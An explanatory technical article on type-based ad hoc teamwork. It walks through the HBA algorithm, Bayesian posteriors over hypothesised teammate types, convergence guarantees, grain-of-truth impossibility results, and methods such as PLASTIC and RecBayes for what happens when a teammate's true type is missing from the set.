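# Type-based ad hoc teamwork when the teammate's true type is not among the hypothesised types

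## How type-based ad hoc teamwork works

Ad hoc teamwork is cooperation with teammates without having trained together or agreed on conventions beforehand. The research problem is to design one agent, the learner, to join a team whose other members the designer cannot change. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), a benchmark of cooperation between language-model agents, traces the idea to a 2005 paper by Bowling and McCracken and its formal definition to 2010. That year, in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues challenged AI researchers to build an agent that collaborates well with previously unknown teammates. Their opening example is a group of strangers in a park who run to help an injured cyclist. The strangers share a goal but perhaps no language, and nobody knows who has a phone or can give first aid. Rescue robots from different countries face a similar problem at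 an earthquake site, as does a trading program that must work with old software nobody can alter any more.

*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists three assumptions that distinguish ad hoc teamwork from related problems. The learner and its teammates do not coordinate before the task starts. The learner cannot change its teammates' policies, although its actions may influence what they do. All of them share an objective, though some teammates may have additional aims that do not conflict with it. Stone and colleagues also proposed comparing two candidate learners by removing a random member from a team known to be competent, putting each candidate in the empty place in turn, and adding up the scores over many teams and tasks.

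They suggested thinking of a good ad hoc teammate as an agent with a toolbox that holds one tool for each class of teammate and a method for recognising which class it has met. The type-based method implements this idea as an algorithm. The designer specifies a set of types, each of which is a rule that gives the probability of every action after every history of play. The learner watches the teammate, shifts its belief towards the types that predicted the observed actions well, and plans its own actions using the types weighted by that belief. Because each type covers every possible situation, the learner can plan for states it has never visited. It only has to choose among a few candidate behaviours, so a handful of observations may be enough, far fewer than it would need to learn about the teammate from scratch.

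Many current systems do not use an explicit list of types. According to *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), a dominant approach is to train the learner against a large and varied population of teammates. This population largely replaces the list of types, and the same problem may arise when a teammate is unlike any in the population.

### Harsanyi's types

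The word "type" comes from game theory. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, analyses games in which the players do not fully know the rules, for instance each other's payoffs. In one of his examples, two firms compete on price without knowing each other's costs or financial resources. The first firm's best price depends on what it believes about the second firm's costs, on what it thinks the second firm believes about the first firm's costs, and so on without end.

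Harsanyi stopped this regress by adding a lottery before play begins. The lottery draws a vector of attributes for each player, which determines the player's type and fixes its payoffs and how much it knows about the others. Each player sees only its own vector, but all of them know the distribution from which the vectors are drawn, so each can calculate how probable the others' types are given its own. This turns uncertainty about the rules of the game into uncertainty about an earlier chance move, which existing theory could already handle.

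Harsanyi's device requires the possible types and their distribution to be common knowledge. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) reports, from a conversation with the game theorist Reinhard Selten, that this assumption was controversial at the time. It does not hold in ad hoc teamwork, where the learner does not know in advance which teammates it could meet or how often each occurs. *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) therefore keeps Harsanyi's types but lets the designer guess them.

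They also aim for a best response to whatever the learner's teammate actually does, rather than an equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, prescribes behaviour for every player, but the designer controls only one. It also assumes a rationality that people often lack. Some games have several equilibria, some of them with low payoffs.

### The stochastic Bayesian game

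The formal model combines Harsanyi's Bayesian game with Shapley's stochastic game, in which play moves between states. In the version that Albrecht and colleagues use, a stochastic Bayesian game consists of:

- a finite set of states $S$, with an initial state and some terminal states (reaching a terminal state completes the task);
- for each player $i$, a finite set of actions $A_i$, a type space $\Theta_i$, a payoff function $u_i$, and a strategy function $\pi_i(H, a_i, \theta_i)$, the probability that type $\theta_i$ takes action $a_i$ after history $H$;
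- a transition function $T(s, a, s')$, the probability that joint action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$;
- a type distribution $\Upsilon$ over a finite or countable set $\Theta^+$ of true types.

In every state, the game draws a type for each player from $\Upsilon$, and each player sees only its own. The players act at the same time, receive their payoffs and move to the next state. If $\Upsilon$ gives all its probability to one type per player, the distribution is pure and each player keeps the same type throughout. Otherwise it is mixed, and a player's type can change from step to step. Since a strategy may depend on the entire history of states and actions, even one fixed type can describe a teammate who learns.

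The learner knows every element of this game except the true types $\Theta^+$ and the distribution $\Upsilon$, and it sees every state and action. It has a hypothesised set $\Theta^*$ in place of the true types, and a belief that it updates during play in place of $\Upsilon$. The teammate's true type is missing when it is not in $\Theta^*$. This can easily happen because types can differ by any amount in any action probability, so the space of all types is uncountable, while $\Theta^*$ is at most countable and in practice often has fewer than a dozen members.

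A game small enough to work through by hand illustrates the method. Each round, the learner picks Safe, which earns the team 1, or Joint, which earns 1.4 if the teammate helps and nothing otherwise. Whichever it picks, the learner then sees whether the teammate was ready to help. Joint's expected reward is 1.4 times the probability that the teammate helps, so it beats Safe only when that probability exceeds 1/1.4, or about 0.714. The learner starts with equal belief in two hypothesised types, which help in every round with probability 0.9 and 0.2 respectively.

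### HBA, step by step

Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA) is the general algorithm that Albrecht and Ramamoorthy derived from this model. The formulas below are for one teammate.

The learner begins with the likelihood of each hypothesised type $\theta$, the product of the probabilities that the type gave to the actions the teammate actually took:

$$L(H^t \mid \theta) = \prod_{\tau=0}^{t-1} \pi(H^\tau, a^\tau, \theta)$$

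It multiplies this by the prior belief $P(\theta)$ and rescales so that the beliefs add up to one:

$$\Pr(\theta \mid H^t) = \frac{L(H^t \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta' \in \Theta^*} L(H^t \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')}$$

This is the product posterior, the ordinary Bayesian belief over types. Its denominator sums only over the hypothesised types, so the beliefs add up to one even if every type in the set predicts badly. If a type assigns probability zero to an action the teammate takes, its posterior becomes zero and stays there, because multiplying zero by later factors still gives zero. With several teammates, the learner usually keeps a separate posterior for each and multiplies them, assuming that their types are independent.

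In the small game, the learner at first expects help with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. Joint is then worth 0.77, so the learner plays Safe. If the teammate helps, the likelihoods of that action under the two types are 0.9 and 0.2, and belief in the helpful type rises to 0.45/0.55, or 0.818. The predicted probability of help becomes 0.773, just above the threshold, and Joint is worth about 1.08.

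| Teammate's actions so far | Belief in the 0.9 type | Predicted chance of help | Value of Joint | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.77 | Safe |
| help | 0.818 | 0.773 | 1.08 | Joint |
| no help | 0.111 | 0.278 | 0.39 | Safe |
| help, help | 0.953 | 0.867 | 1.21 | Joint |
| help, no help | 0.360 | 0.452 | 0.63 | Safe |

These values cover one round. In most tasks an action also changes what can happen afterwards, so HBA computes a long-term expected payoff for each of its own actions $a_i$, averaging over types and over what each type might do:

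$$E(H, a_i) = \sum_{\theta \in \Theta^*} \Pr(\theta \mid H) \sum_{a_j} \pi(H, a_j, \theta)\; Q(H, a_i, a_j)$$

Here $Q$ is the value of the joint action $a = (a_i, a_j)$ in the current state $s$. It consists of the immediate payoff plus the value of playing as well as possible from the next state on, with later payoffs shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$Q(H, a_i, a_j) = \sum_{s'} T(s, a, s') \left[ u_i(s, a) + \gamma \max_{a_i'} E(\langle H, a, s' \rangle, a_i') \right]$$

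The second formula is a Bellman recursion, which defines the value of acting now in terms of the value of acting later. Together, the two formulas expand a tree of possible futures and weight each branch by its probability under the learner's beliefs. HBA then takes the action with the highest $E$, breaking ties at random.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's original definition uses the belief from the real history throughout this tree, whereas in the later formulation by Albrecht and colleagues the learner revises its belief along each imagined branch, as it would if those events took place. In two rounds of the small game with no discounting, Safe followed by the best second move is worth 2 with a frozen belief, because Joint is still valued at 0.77 in round two. With revision, the learner foresees a 0.55 probability that it will see help and then switch to Joint for 1.08, so the same opening is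 worth 2.045.

The extra 0.045 is the value of information. Because the recursion includes it, the later form of HBA needs no separate rule for exploration. In the small game, the learner gets this information whatever it does. If it could see the teammate's choice only by picking Joint, then in a long enough game HBA would sometimes pick Joint to learn the teammate's type, even when another action had a higher expected immediate payoff. Albrecht and colleagues point out that this reasoning assumes the true type is in the set. The learner can value an experiment only for how well it distinguishes between the types already in that set.

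The full tree grows exponentially with factors such as the number of players, actions and states, so implementations cut it off at a fixed depth or sample from it. In Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's smaller simulations, the learner tried out three hypothetical sequences of up to 20 steps after each real move.

### What it can mean for a type to be missing

The mildest case is a type with slightly wrong probabilities. Suppose the teammate in the small game helps with probability 0.8. Neither hypothesised type is right, but a learner that settles on the 0.9 type still plays the best response, Joint. It expects 1.26 per round and gets 1.12 on average. If the true probability were 0.7, the same belief would lead it to the wrong action, since Joint would earn 0.98 and Safe would earn 1. The effect of an error therefore depends on which side of the threshold between Joint and Safe the true probability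 lies, as well as on the size of the error.

A type can also have the right structure and a wrong parameter. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested this in level-based foraging, a grid world in which players collect food. Collecting a heavy item takes several players standing next to it whose skill levels add up to the item's level. They wrote four kinds of fixed behaviour, each with a sight radius. One, for example, always walks to the nearest visible food, and another walks to the food nearest the centre of the visible players. In one experiment the real teammates could see 3, 5 or 7 cells, while the hypothesised types had unlimited sight. Such a type predicts correctly when the relevant food is within the teammate's view, but can be badly wrong when it isn't.

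A teammate may also switch between types that are all in the hypothesised set, while its overall behaviour matches none of them. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of a player with two types, one that always plays A and one that always plays B, with one drawn at random with equal probability each round. Once the learner has seen both actions, both types have a likelihood of zero, so the product posterior is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Over time this player is equivalent to one that flips a coin to choose between A and B, which is not among the hypothesised types. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy expected something like this from people, and when they tried HBA on visitors to a science exhibition, they assumed that each person would switch between a few simple behaviours.

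Teammates who learn or react raise a further difficulty, because the learner's own actions affect the evidence it sees. Suppose a teammate in the small game helps only if the learner played Joint in the previous round. The learner starts with Safe, sees no help, lowers its belief in the helpful type to 0.111 and keeps playing Safe forever, since each round seems to confirm that the teammate is unhelpful. If it had always played Joint, it would have earned 0 in the first round and 1.4 in every later round. Planning with the two hypothesised types cannot reveal this opportunity, because both describe a teammate who ignores what the learner does.

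The most extreme case is a teammate with a wholly different plan, such as one who helps in every odd round and never in an even one. The best response is to play Joint in odd rounds and Safe in even ones, for an average payoff of 1.2. The learner instead plays Safe in round one, sees the teammate help, and switches to Joint in round two, when the teammate doesn't help. It then plays Safe in every later round, for an average close to 1. Neither hypothesised type can represent a pattern over time, and the posterior drifts to the 0.2 type although the teammate helps half the time.

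These cases often occur together. In the hardest of Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's foraging simulations, a learner and two teammates played on a ten-by-ten grid. The teammates had limited sight or used one of two learning algorithms, and each had a one-in-five chance of being "defective" and changing type at random every 10 to 30 steps. The hypothesised set contained only the four fixed behaviours with unlimited sight, so it included no true type. In completed tasks, HBA with the product posterior still earned more than twice as much per time step as three algorithms that learn without types. It finished 83 per cent of its tasks, compared with 73 to 75 per cent for the others.

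This was partly because the teammates' learning algorithms had come to behave much like two of the fixed types, and the posterior often gave those two high probability instead of the true types. The hypothesised set therefore contained close substitutes for the missing types, and the comparison was with methods that had to learn their teammates' behaviour from scratch. The result is encouraging for cases where a hypothesised type is close to the true one, but it provides little evidence about teammates who resemble none of the types in the set.

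Most work on the method assumes that such cases don't arise. Mirsky and colleagues say it is typical to assume that a teammate's type stays fixed and that the hypothesised set contains a good representation of the teammate. The formal analysis of beliefs by Albrecht and colleagues, including the theorem that the learner's predictions eventually become correct, requires the true types themselves to be in the set. Requiring only a good representation is looser and probably more realistic, but it comes with no measure of how good the representation must be. Newer systems often build in the stricter assumption. *ReCollab* (2025), which uses a language model to recognise teammates, draws each teammate from a finite list of types and prepares a best response to every one. *RecBayes* (2025) trains a classifier to pick out the current team and task from a set of known teams and tasks, without ever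 observing the teammates' actions. Evaluation, however, has moved towards held-out teammates, which the learner did not meet in training. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for ad hoc teamwork research, treats testing on them as standard practice.

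## What is guaranteed when the true type is in the set

The main guarantee for HBA comes from a 1993 result about repeated games. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat one game forever, hold Bayesian beliefs about each other's strategies and play a best response to those beliefs. They assumed absolute continuity, which means that every event with positive true probability also has positive probability under each player's beliefs. Under this assumption, they proved that the players' predictions of future play come arbitrarily close to the truth and that play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium. *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019), a corrected version of a 2014 conference paper, extends the result about predictions to HBA and to games with many states.

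Their Theorem 1 assumes that the teammate keeps one type throughout, that the hypothesised set contains this type, and that the learner uses the product posterior with a positive prior for every type. For any $\epsilon > 0$ there is then a time after which, at every later time $\tau$,

$$(1-\epsilon)\,P_{\Pr}(H^\tau, H^\infty) \;\le\; P_\Upsilon(H^\tau, H^\infty) \;\le\; (1+\epsilon)\,P_{\Pr}(H^\tau, H^\infty)$$

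for every continuation with positive true probability. Here $P_\Upsilon$ is the true probability that the history so far, $H^\tau$, continues as in the infinite history $H^\infty$, and $P_{\Pr}$ is the probability that the learner gives to the same continuation. The bound covers the whole future course of play as well as the next action. It comes with no rate, so a designer cannot read off how many rounds the learner needs.

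### Where the proof needs the true type

Before play starts, the learner's probability for any event $E$ is an average over its types, weighted by the prior. If the true type $\theta^+$ is one of them, then

$$P_{\Pr}(E) = \sum_{\theta \in \Theta^*} P(\theta)\,P_\theta(E) \;\ge\; P(\theta^+)\,P_{\theta^+}(E)$$

Any event with positive true probability therefore has positive probability under the learner's beliefs, a condition called absolute continuity. The proof uses the assumption about the true type only at this step. The rest of the proof translates the game into Kalai and Lehrer's model, which has players but no environment. In their appendix, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy add a player called nature, whose actions are the game's state transitions, and then apply Kalai and Lehrer's 1993 result.

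The inequality also limits how much predictive accuracy the learner can lose by not knowing the type. However long the game lasts, the total log-likelihood of the teammate's actions is at most $\ln(1/P(\theta^+))$ higher under the true type than under the learner's predictions. With two equally likely types the bound is 0.69, and with a hundred it is 4.6. Adding types therefore reduces predictive accuracy only slightly, provided that the true type is in the set.

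Absolute continuity is slightly weaker than having the true type in the set. Suppose a teammate in the small game with Safe and Joint helps with probability 0.5 in each of the first ten rounds and 0.9 after that. Neither hypothesised type (0.9 or 0.2) is right, but the condition holds, because the 0.9 type gives positive probability to anything that can happen in the first ten rounds and matches the teammate afterwards. A teammate who helps with probability 0.8 in every round violates the condition, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply. This teammate is certain to help in 80 per cent of rounds in the long run, and both hypothesised types give that event probability zero.

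### Correct predictions without the right type

The 2014 paper originally made the stronger claim that HBA would eventually learn the teammate's type. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy withdrew this claim in a corrigendum because they had wrongly assumed that a player who predicts correctly must know the true type.

Albrecht and colleagues give a counterexample with two actions, C and D. The teammate plays C as long as the learner played C in the previous round. If the learner played D, the teammate switches to D forever with probability 0.1 under one type and 0.5 under the other. A learner that always plays C gets no evidence about this probability, so its belief in each type stays at one half. If it plays D once and the teammate switches immediately, Bayes' rule raises its belief in the 0.5 type to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 0.833. The belief then stays there because both types now play D with certainty.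 If the true probability was 0.1, the learner is 83 per cent confident in the wrong type but still predicts every later action correctly.

The error matters for actions the learner has not taken. The learner that always plays C estimates the chance of permanent punishment as 0.3, when the true chance is 0.1 or 0.5, and this estimate never improves. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes the same limitation in a more general setting. A Bayesian agent's estimate of the value of its own policy becomes correct, but the agent typically does not learn to predict what would follow actions it never tries.

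This can reduce the learner's payoff even when its set contains the true type. Suppose the two hypothesised types in the small game are now a teammate who never helps, with prior 0.9, and one who helps whenever the learner played Joint in the previous round, with prior 0.1. The game lasts 20 rounds, without discounting, and the teammate is the responsive type. Always playing Joint would earn nothing in the first round and 1.4 in each of the other 19, for a total of 26.6. But the learner must give up a payoff of 1 to find out which type it faces. Its best plan that includes such a test has an expected total of 19.58, against 20 for playing Safe throughout, so HBA plays Safe in all 20 rounds. Its predictions are perfect, because under both types a teammate who sees only Safe will not help.

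Albrecht and colleagues found a related effect in experiments on 78 repeated two-player, two-action games. HBA's ten hypothesised types always included the other player's true type, and HBA often identified it within three to five rounds. The choice of prior still changed HBA's long-run payoffs, in many cases by a statistically significant amount. The prior influenced HBA's first moves, and the other player adapted to them, which changed later play.

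### When the type changes during play

Theorem 1 does not cover a teammate whose type the game keeps redrawing, such as the earlier player with an always-A type and an always-B type, who makes the product posterior undefined. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's alternative is the sum posterior, which adds up the probabilities that a type gave to the observed actions instead of multiplying them:

$$L(H^t \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1} \pi(H^\tau, a^\tau, \theta)$$

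A type that gave the action taken probability zero now just gains nothing in that round. If the game draws the A type and the B type equally often, each gains 1 in about half the rounds, so the beliefs correctly settle at one half each.

The sum posterior can fail to converge to the true type even when the product posterior does. Suppose the teammate always plays A, and the set contains this true type and a second type that chooses between A and B with a fair coin. After ten rounds, the product posterior gives the coin-flipper a belief of 1/1025. In the sum, the true type gains 1 per round and the coin-flipper gains 0.5, so the beliefs are 2/3 and 1/3 after the first round and never move towards the correct values of 1 and 0.

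Two quantities determine when this kind of failure disappears. Average overlap measures how far the types agree on the actions that the teammate takes:

$$\mathrm{AO}(H^t) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1} \big[\,|\Lambda^\tau| \ge 2\,\big]\; \frac{1}{|\Theta^*|}\sum_{\theta \in \Theta^*} \pi(H^\tau, a^\tau, \theta)$$

$\Lambda^\tau$ is the set of types that gave the observed action positive probability, and the bracket equals 1 if there are at least two of them and 0 otherwise. Average stochasticity measures how random the types are, from 0 for deterministic types to 1 for types that choose uniformly among the teammate's $|A|$ actions:

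$$\mathrm{AS}(H^t) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1} \frac{1}{|\Theta^*|}\sum_{\theta \in \Theta^*} \frac{1 - \max_{a} \pi(H^\tau, a, \theta)}{1 - 1/|A|}$$

In the coin-flipper example, the overlap is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 and the stochasticity is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. By Theorem 2, the sum posterior converges to the true type distribution $\Upsilon$ if both quantities go to zero as the game continues.

In the proof, the sum for type $\theta$ grows on average by $\sum_a F(a)\,\pi(a,\theta)$ per round, where $F(a)$ is the true probability of action $a$, averaged over the true types. Without overlap, only $\theta$ contributes to $F(a)$ for the actions that $\theta$ might take, so the gain reduces to $\Upsilon(\theta)\sum_a \pi(a,\theta)^2$. If the types are also deterministic, the sum of squares is 1 and the gain is $\Upsilon(\theta)$.

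This argument needs every true type to be in the set for two reasons. First, overlap is a property of the hypothesised types, so it can exclude contributions only from true types that are among them. Second, the gains must add up to one, or rescaling will distort them. If the designer had left out the B type and included a type that always plays C, the A type would gain in only half of the rounds but still end up with a belief of 1.

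The proof also drops the prior, although the posterior formula includes it. Evidence eventually outweighs any positive prior under the product posterior, but not under the sum posterior. If the priors are 0.9 for the A type and 0.1 for the B type, and the game draws them equally often, the sum posterior's beliefs tend to 0.9 and 0.1 instead of one half each. Theorem 2 therefore also needs a uniform prior.

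Albrecht and colleagues defend the two conditions on practical grounds. Learning agents usually explore at random early on and become more deterministic later, and designers should avoid near-identical types anyway because they waste planning time. Still, many useful types violate the conditions. In the original small game, if the 0.9 type is true, the sum posterior assigns it a probability of only 0.76 in the long run. The learner then predicts help with probability 0.73, barely above the 0.714 at which Joint becomes worthwhile. When a designer can guess how a teammate mixes its types, it may be simpler to add the mixture as a separate type. The player who alternates at random between A and B then counts as a fixed coin-flipper, and Theorem 1 applies.

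With several teammates, their types may also depend on each other. Suppose that two teammates each have the A type or the B type, and that the game always gives them different ones. Separate sum posteriors assign 0.25 to each of the four combinations, although two of these never occur. The correlated posterior keeps one sum for each combination of types:

$$\Pr(\theta_{-i} \mid H^t) = \eta\, P(\theta_{-i}) \sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1} \prod_{j \ne i} \pi_j(H^\tau, a_j^\tau, \theta_j)$$

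Here $\theta_{-i}$ lists one type for each teammate and $\eta$ rescales the beliefs to add up to one. Theorem 3 extends the guarantee to correlated types under the same conditions on overlap and stochasticity. Its proof repeats the growth-rate argument, so it relies on the true types in the same way. The number of type combinations grows exponentially with the number of teammates, so for five teammates with ten possible types each, the learner must track 100,000 combinations instead of 50 separate beliefs.

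### Can a designer make sure that the true type is there?

A designer cannot include every type, since the hypothesised set is at most countable. But if the teammate is a computer program, a prior could in principle give positive probability to every possible program, because there are only countably many.

It is hard to ensure that the true type is in the set when the teammate is also learning about the learner. Leike and colleagues observe that a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment. The best response to beliefs over a set of strategies therefore tends to lie outside that set, and so does the true type of a teammate who plays such a best response. The grain of truth problem is to find a reasonably large set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs over that set.

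One small solution, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the set of strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies it faces, its best response is also in the set. Leike and colleagues point out that this no longer holds once the set includes Tit-for-Tat, which copies the other player's last move. The best response may then be to cooperate right after the other player has defected, to find out whether that player will cooperate in return, and no strategy in the enlarged set does this.

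Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proved that the problem is widespread. In many infinitely repeated games, if players optimise against beliefs that satisfy a diversity condition called neutrality, each chooses a strategy that the other was certain would not occur. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, which appeared in its final form in 2005, generalised this to an impossibility theorem. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, restate it as four properties that no set of strategies can combine:

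- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- **Caution and symmetry:** a simple change to a strategy in the set, such as renaming its actions, gives another strategy in the set.
- **Purity:** for every randomising strategy, the set also contains a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomising strategy gives more than some fixed probability.
- **Consistency:** each player always has a strategy in the set that is close to a best response.

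The theorem applies to games in which no action is at least as good as every other action whatever the other player does, and in which the highest payoff a player can guarantee with a single fixed action is lower than the payoff it could get by responding to an opponent trying to minimise its payoff.

This does not require rivalry between the players. Suppose two players each choose A or B, and both earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. A fixed action guarantees a player only 0, while a player averages 0.5 even against a coin-flipper, so the game qualifies. Suppose also that the learner's best response is a deterministic rule in the set. Swapping A and B in that rule gives a teammate who mismatches the learner in every round, so the learner's rule earns 0 against it. By caution and symmetry, this teammate is also in the set. But by learnability, the learner comes to predict the teammate's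 actions and could then match them, so the rule was not a best response.

A teammate who plays A, B, A, B will mismatch a learner who plays B, A, B, A without ill will, so ad hoc teamwork's assumption of a shared goal is not enough reason for a designer to leave out the mismatching teammate. The theorem does not apply to some cooperative games. In the small game, the condition on payoffs fails because Safe secures 1 and a teammate who never helps can hold the learner to exactly 1.

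Foster and Young published a different impossibility result in 2001. As Wyeth and colleagues explain it, the players' payoffs change by small random amounts drawn from a continuous distribution. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. A rational player randomises only when both actions have equal value, and the random changes give an exact tie probability zero. The players therefore act deterministically, and if they could predict each other, the losing player would switch. With probability one, they neither learn to predict each other nor reach a Nash equilibrium. This reasoning depends on a conflict of interest. In the A-or-B matching game, two deterministic players can predict each other perfectly and have no reason to change.

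Both impossibility results concern players who all optimise against beliefs about each other. They do not apply to a learner whose teammates follow fixed scripts, in which case the designer only has to guess the scripts.

### A large set with a grain of truth

Leike and colleagues got around the impossibility results by giving all players access to a reflective oracle. This idealised device answers whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, even if the program itself consults the oracle. Such questions normally lead to paradox, because a program could query the oracle about its own output and then do the opposite. A reflective oracle avoids this by answering at random when the true probability is exactly $p$. With $p = 1/2$, such a program receives each answer equally often, so it outputs 0 and 1 equally often, which makes the random answer consistent.

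With the oracle, players can reason about one another without an infinite regress. The resulting set of strategies is countable and contains every computable strategy and best responses to a wide range of priors over the set itself. Wyeth and colleagues argue that the 2016 paper did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, because it concentrated on games whose rules the players do not know. They supply the missing proof for Bayesian players who repeat a known game. Nachbar's theorem does not apply to their set because the set violates purity, as it contains a randomising strategy that no deterministic member can imitate. Foster and Young's theorem does not apply because the payoffs cannot change by arbitrary real amounts and the oracle can make the values of two actions exactly equal.

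Even a grain of truth does not guarantee good play when the rules of the game are unknown. Leike and colleagues construct priors under which an agent expects never to earn a reward again if it departs from a particular policy. In their example, two such agents play matching pennies, one repeating heads, heads, tails and the other always playing heads. They win two thirds and one third of the rounds respectively, and neither ever tries anything else. Agents explore more if they use Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random from its beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. These agents converge to an approximate equilibrium.

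These constructions are far from a practical method for choosing types. A computer can approximate a suitable oracle ever more closely, but it cannot tell when the approximation is good enough. Wyeth and colleagues also find it hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) builds a related oracle that answers questions about a universal predictor, so the predictor's hypotheses include worlds containing other agents that use it. That setup also relies on something the agents share. A common oracle settles in advance which of several consistent sets of mutual predictions the players will use, and teammates in ad hoc teamwork have no such prior agreement.

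## Choosing types by hand, from data or from the game

In practice, designers build small sets of types from what they know about the task and about the teammates who might turn up. The work has five steps:

1. List the behaviours that the task allows. In a foraging task, for example, these are the rules by which a player might choose its next piece of food.
2. Write a program for each behaviour, or learn one from recorded play.
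3. Remove near-duplicates.
4. Set the prior belief in each type.
5. Check that the learner can plan with the set in the time it has between moves.

The first two steps largely determine whether the set will include the true type. Designers have taken types from experts, records of past teammates, and the game's payoffs.

### Rules written by experts

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy wrote four foraging behaviours that amount to combinations of two choices. A player heads for the food nearest to itself or nearest to the group, and it either ignores skill levels or picks only food that it (or the group, in the second case) is skilled enough to collect. Under all four rules, the player tries to collect the chosen food once next to it and wanders at random if it sees none. Each rule can have any of three sight radii, which makes twelve types. A designer can also leave a parameter such as the sight radius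 open and let the learner estimate it during play.

For their science exhibition, where 427 visitors played against computer programs, they wrote types for human players in two games. The five types for the repeated prisoner's dilemma were a player who always cooperates, Tit-for-Tat, a variant of it that looks at the opponent's last two moves, an optimist and a pessimist. None of them always defects. Of the six types for rock-paper-scissors, one copies the opponent's last move, another repeats its own move unless it has just lost, two avoid their own recent moves, and two assume that the opponent avoids its recent moves and play accordingly.

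These short lists worked fairly well. In rock-paper-scissors, HBA had a winning rate of 53.7 per cent, compared with 44.0 per cent for an algorithm that learns how often the opponent plays each action. In the prisoner's dilemma, HBA earned about as much as a similar learning algorithm but was better at establishing cooperation. In over 28 per cent of its games, HBA and the visitor both cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds, which never happened with the other algorithm.

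It is harder to tell how well the types described the visitors. In rock-paper-scissors, a type stayed the most probable under HBA for only 2.46 rounds on average. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy interpret this as visitors switching between simple strategies, but a visitor who fitted none of the six types could produce the same result. They also acknowledge that writing types by hand becomes cumbersome in complex tasks. Hand-written types are also limited to the behaviours an expert thinks of.

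### Models learned from past teammates

PLASTIC, a framework that Samuel Barrett, Peter Stone and colleagues described in 2017, builds its library from experience with earlier teammates. According to Mirsky and colleagues, these teammates were programs that many students had written for an assignment, so their variety did not depend on one expert's imagination. In the PLASTIC-Model version, the learner fits a decision tree to a past teammate's recorded actions. The tree predicts the teammate's next action from features of the current situation, and these trees are the learner's types. If a new teammate differs from all the old ones, transfer learning can combine old records with a few new observations.

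Planning with such models becomes difficult when a task has many states and actions, as simulated robot soccer does. PLASTIC-Policy avoids this by storing a ready-made policy for each past team. It also stores records of how play moved from one state to the next, which it uses to recognise the current team. The learner searches each past team's records for the state most similar to the one it was just in, then compares the next state in the record with the one that actually followed. For example, if the learner has the ball in midfield and its teammates run towards the goal, a past team that ran forward in a similar situation receives a higher likelihood than one that stayed back.

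Stored policies are less useful when familiar individuals appear in new combinations. With ten individual models, a learner can represent all 220 possible groups of three, counting groups that repeat a model, whereas a library of whole-team policies would need an entry for each group. Mirsky and colleagues therefore consider planning with individual types more suitable for teams whose composition is new to the learner.

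PLASTIC assumes that the learner sees the full state of the environment and its teammates' actions. *RecBayes* removes both requirements. The learner first practises with each known combination of team and task, recording only its own actions and its own limited observations. From this practice it trains a policy for each combination. It then trains a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step, to identify the combination from the record so far. During play, the network gives each known combination $k$ a probability $p_t(k)$, and the learner chooses action $a$ with probability

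$$\pi_t(a) = \sum_{k} p_t(k)\,\pi^k(a)$$

where $\pi^k$ is the policy for combination $k$.

This rule averages policies, whereas HBA averages expected payoffs. In the small game, suppose the learner's belief in the 0.9 type is 0.6. The predicted probability of help is then 0.62, so Joint is worth 0.87 and HBA plays Safe for a payoff of 1. A learner that mixes policies would play Joint 60 per cent of the time, for an expected payoff of 0.92. The difference disappears once the learner is confident about its teammate. Until then, the mixing rule can choose actions that have a lower expected payoff under the learner's own beliefs.

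The tests in *RecBayes* used foraging and a game in which predators chase prey, on grids with up to 970,200 states. The learner saw only a five-by-five area around itself. Each team followed one of three strategies, and the tasks differed in the direction from which each member had to approach its target. The learner's score was scaled so that 0 matches a random player and 1 matches the team member it replaced. *RecBayes* counts scores above 0.90 as near-optimal. One version of the learner achieved this in 10 of the 12 sets of tests, and another did in 11.

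That threshold is easy to meet because random play is so slow. In the larger foraging grid, the better version of the learner took 33.9 steps on average when it had to identify the task, compared with 9.3 for the original team member and 411.8 for the random player. The learner therefore scored 0.94 although it took more than three times as long as the original team member. A learner trained in the same way but told the task beforehand took 21.5 steps, so imperfect recognition accounts for only about half of the delay. The learner was also tested only with teams it knew. With a new team, its network would still divide all its belief among the known teams, as HBA does among its types.

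### Types generated from the payoffs

If there are no experts or past teammates to draw on, a designer can use the game's payoffs to infer how a sensible player might behave. Albrecht and colleagues used three methods to generate types for games with two players and two actions.

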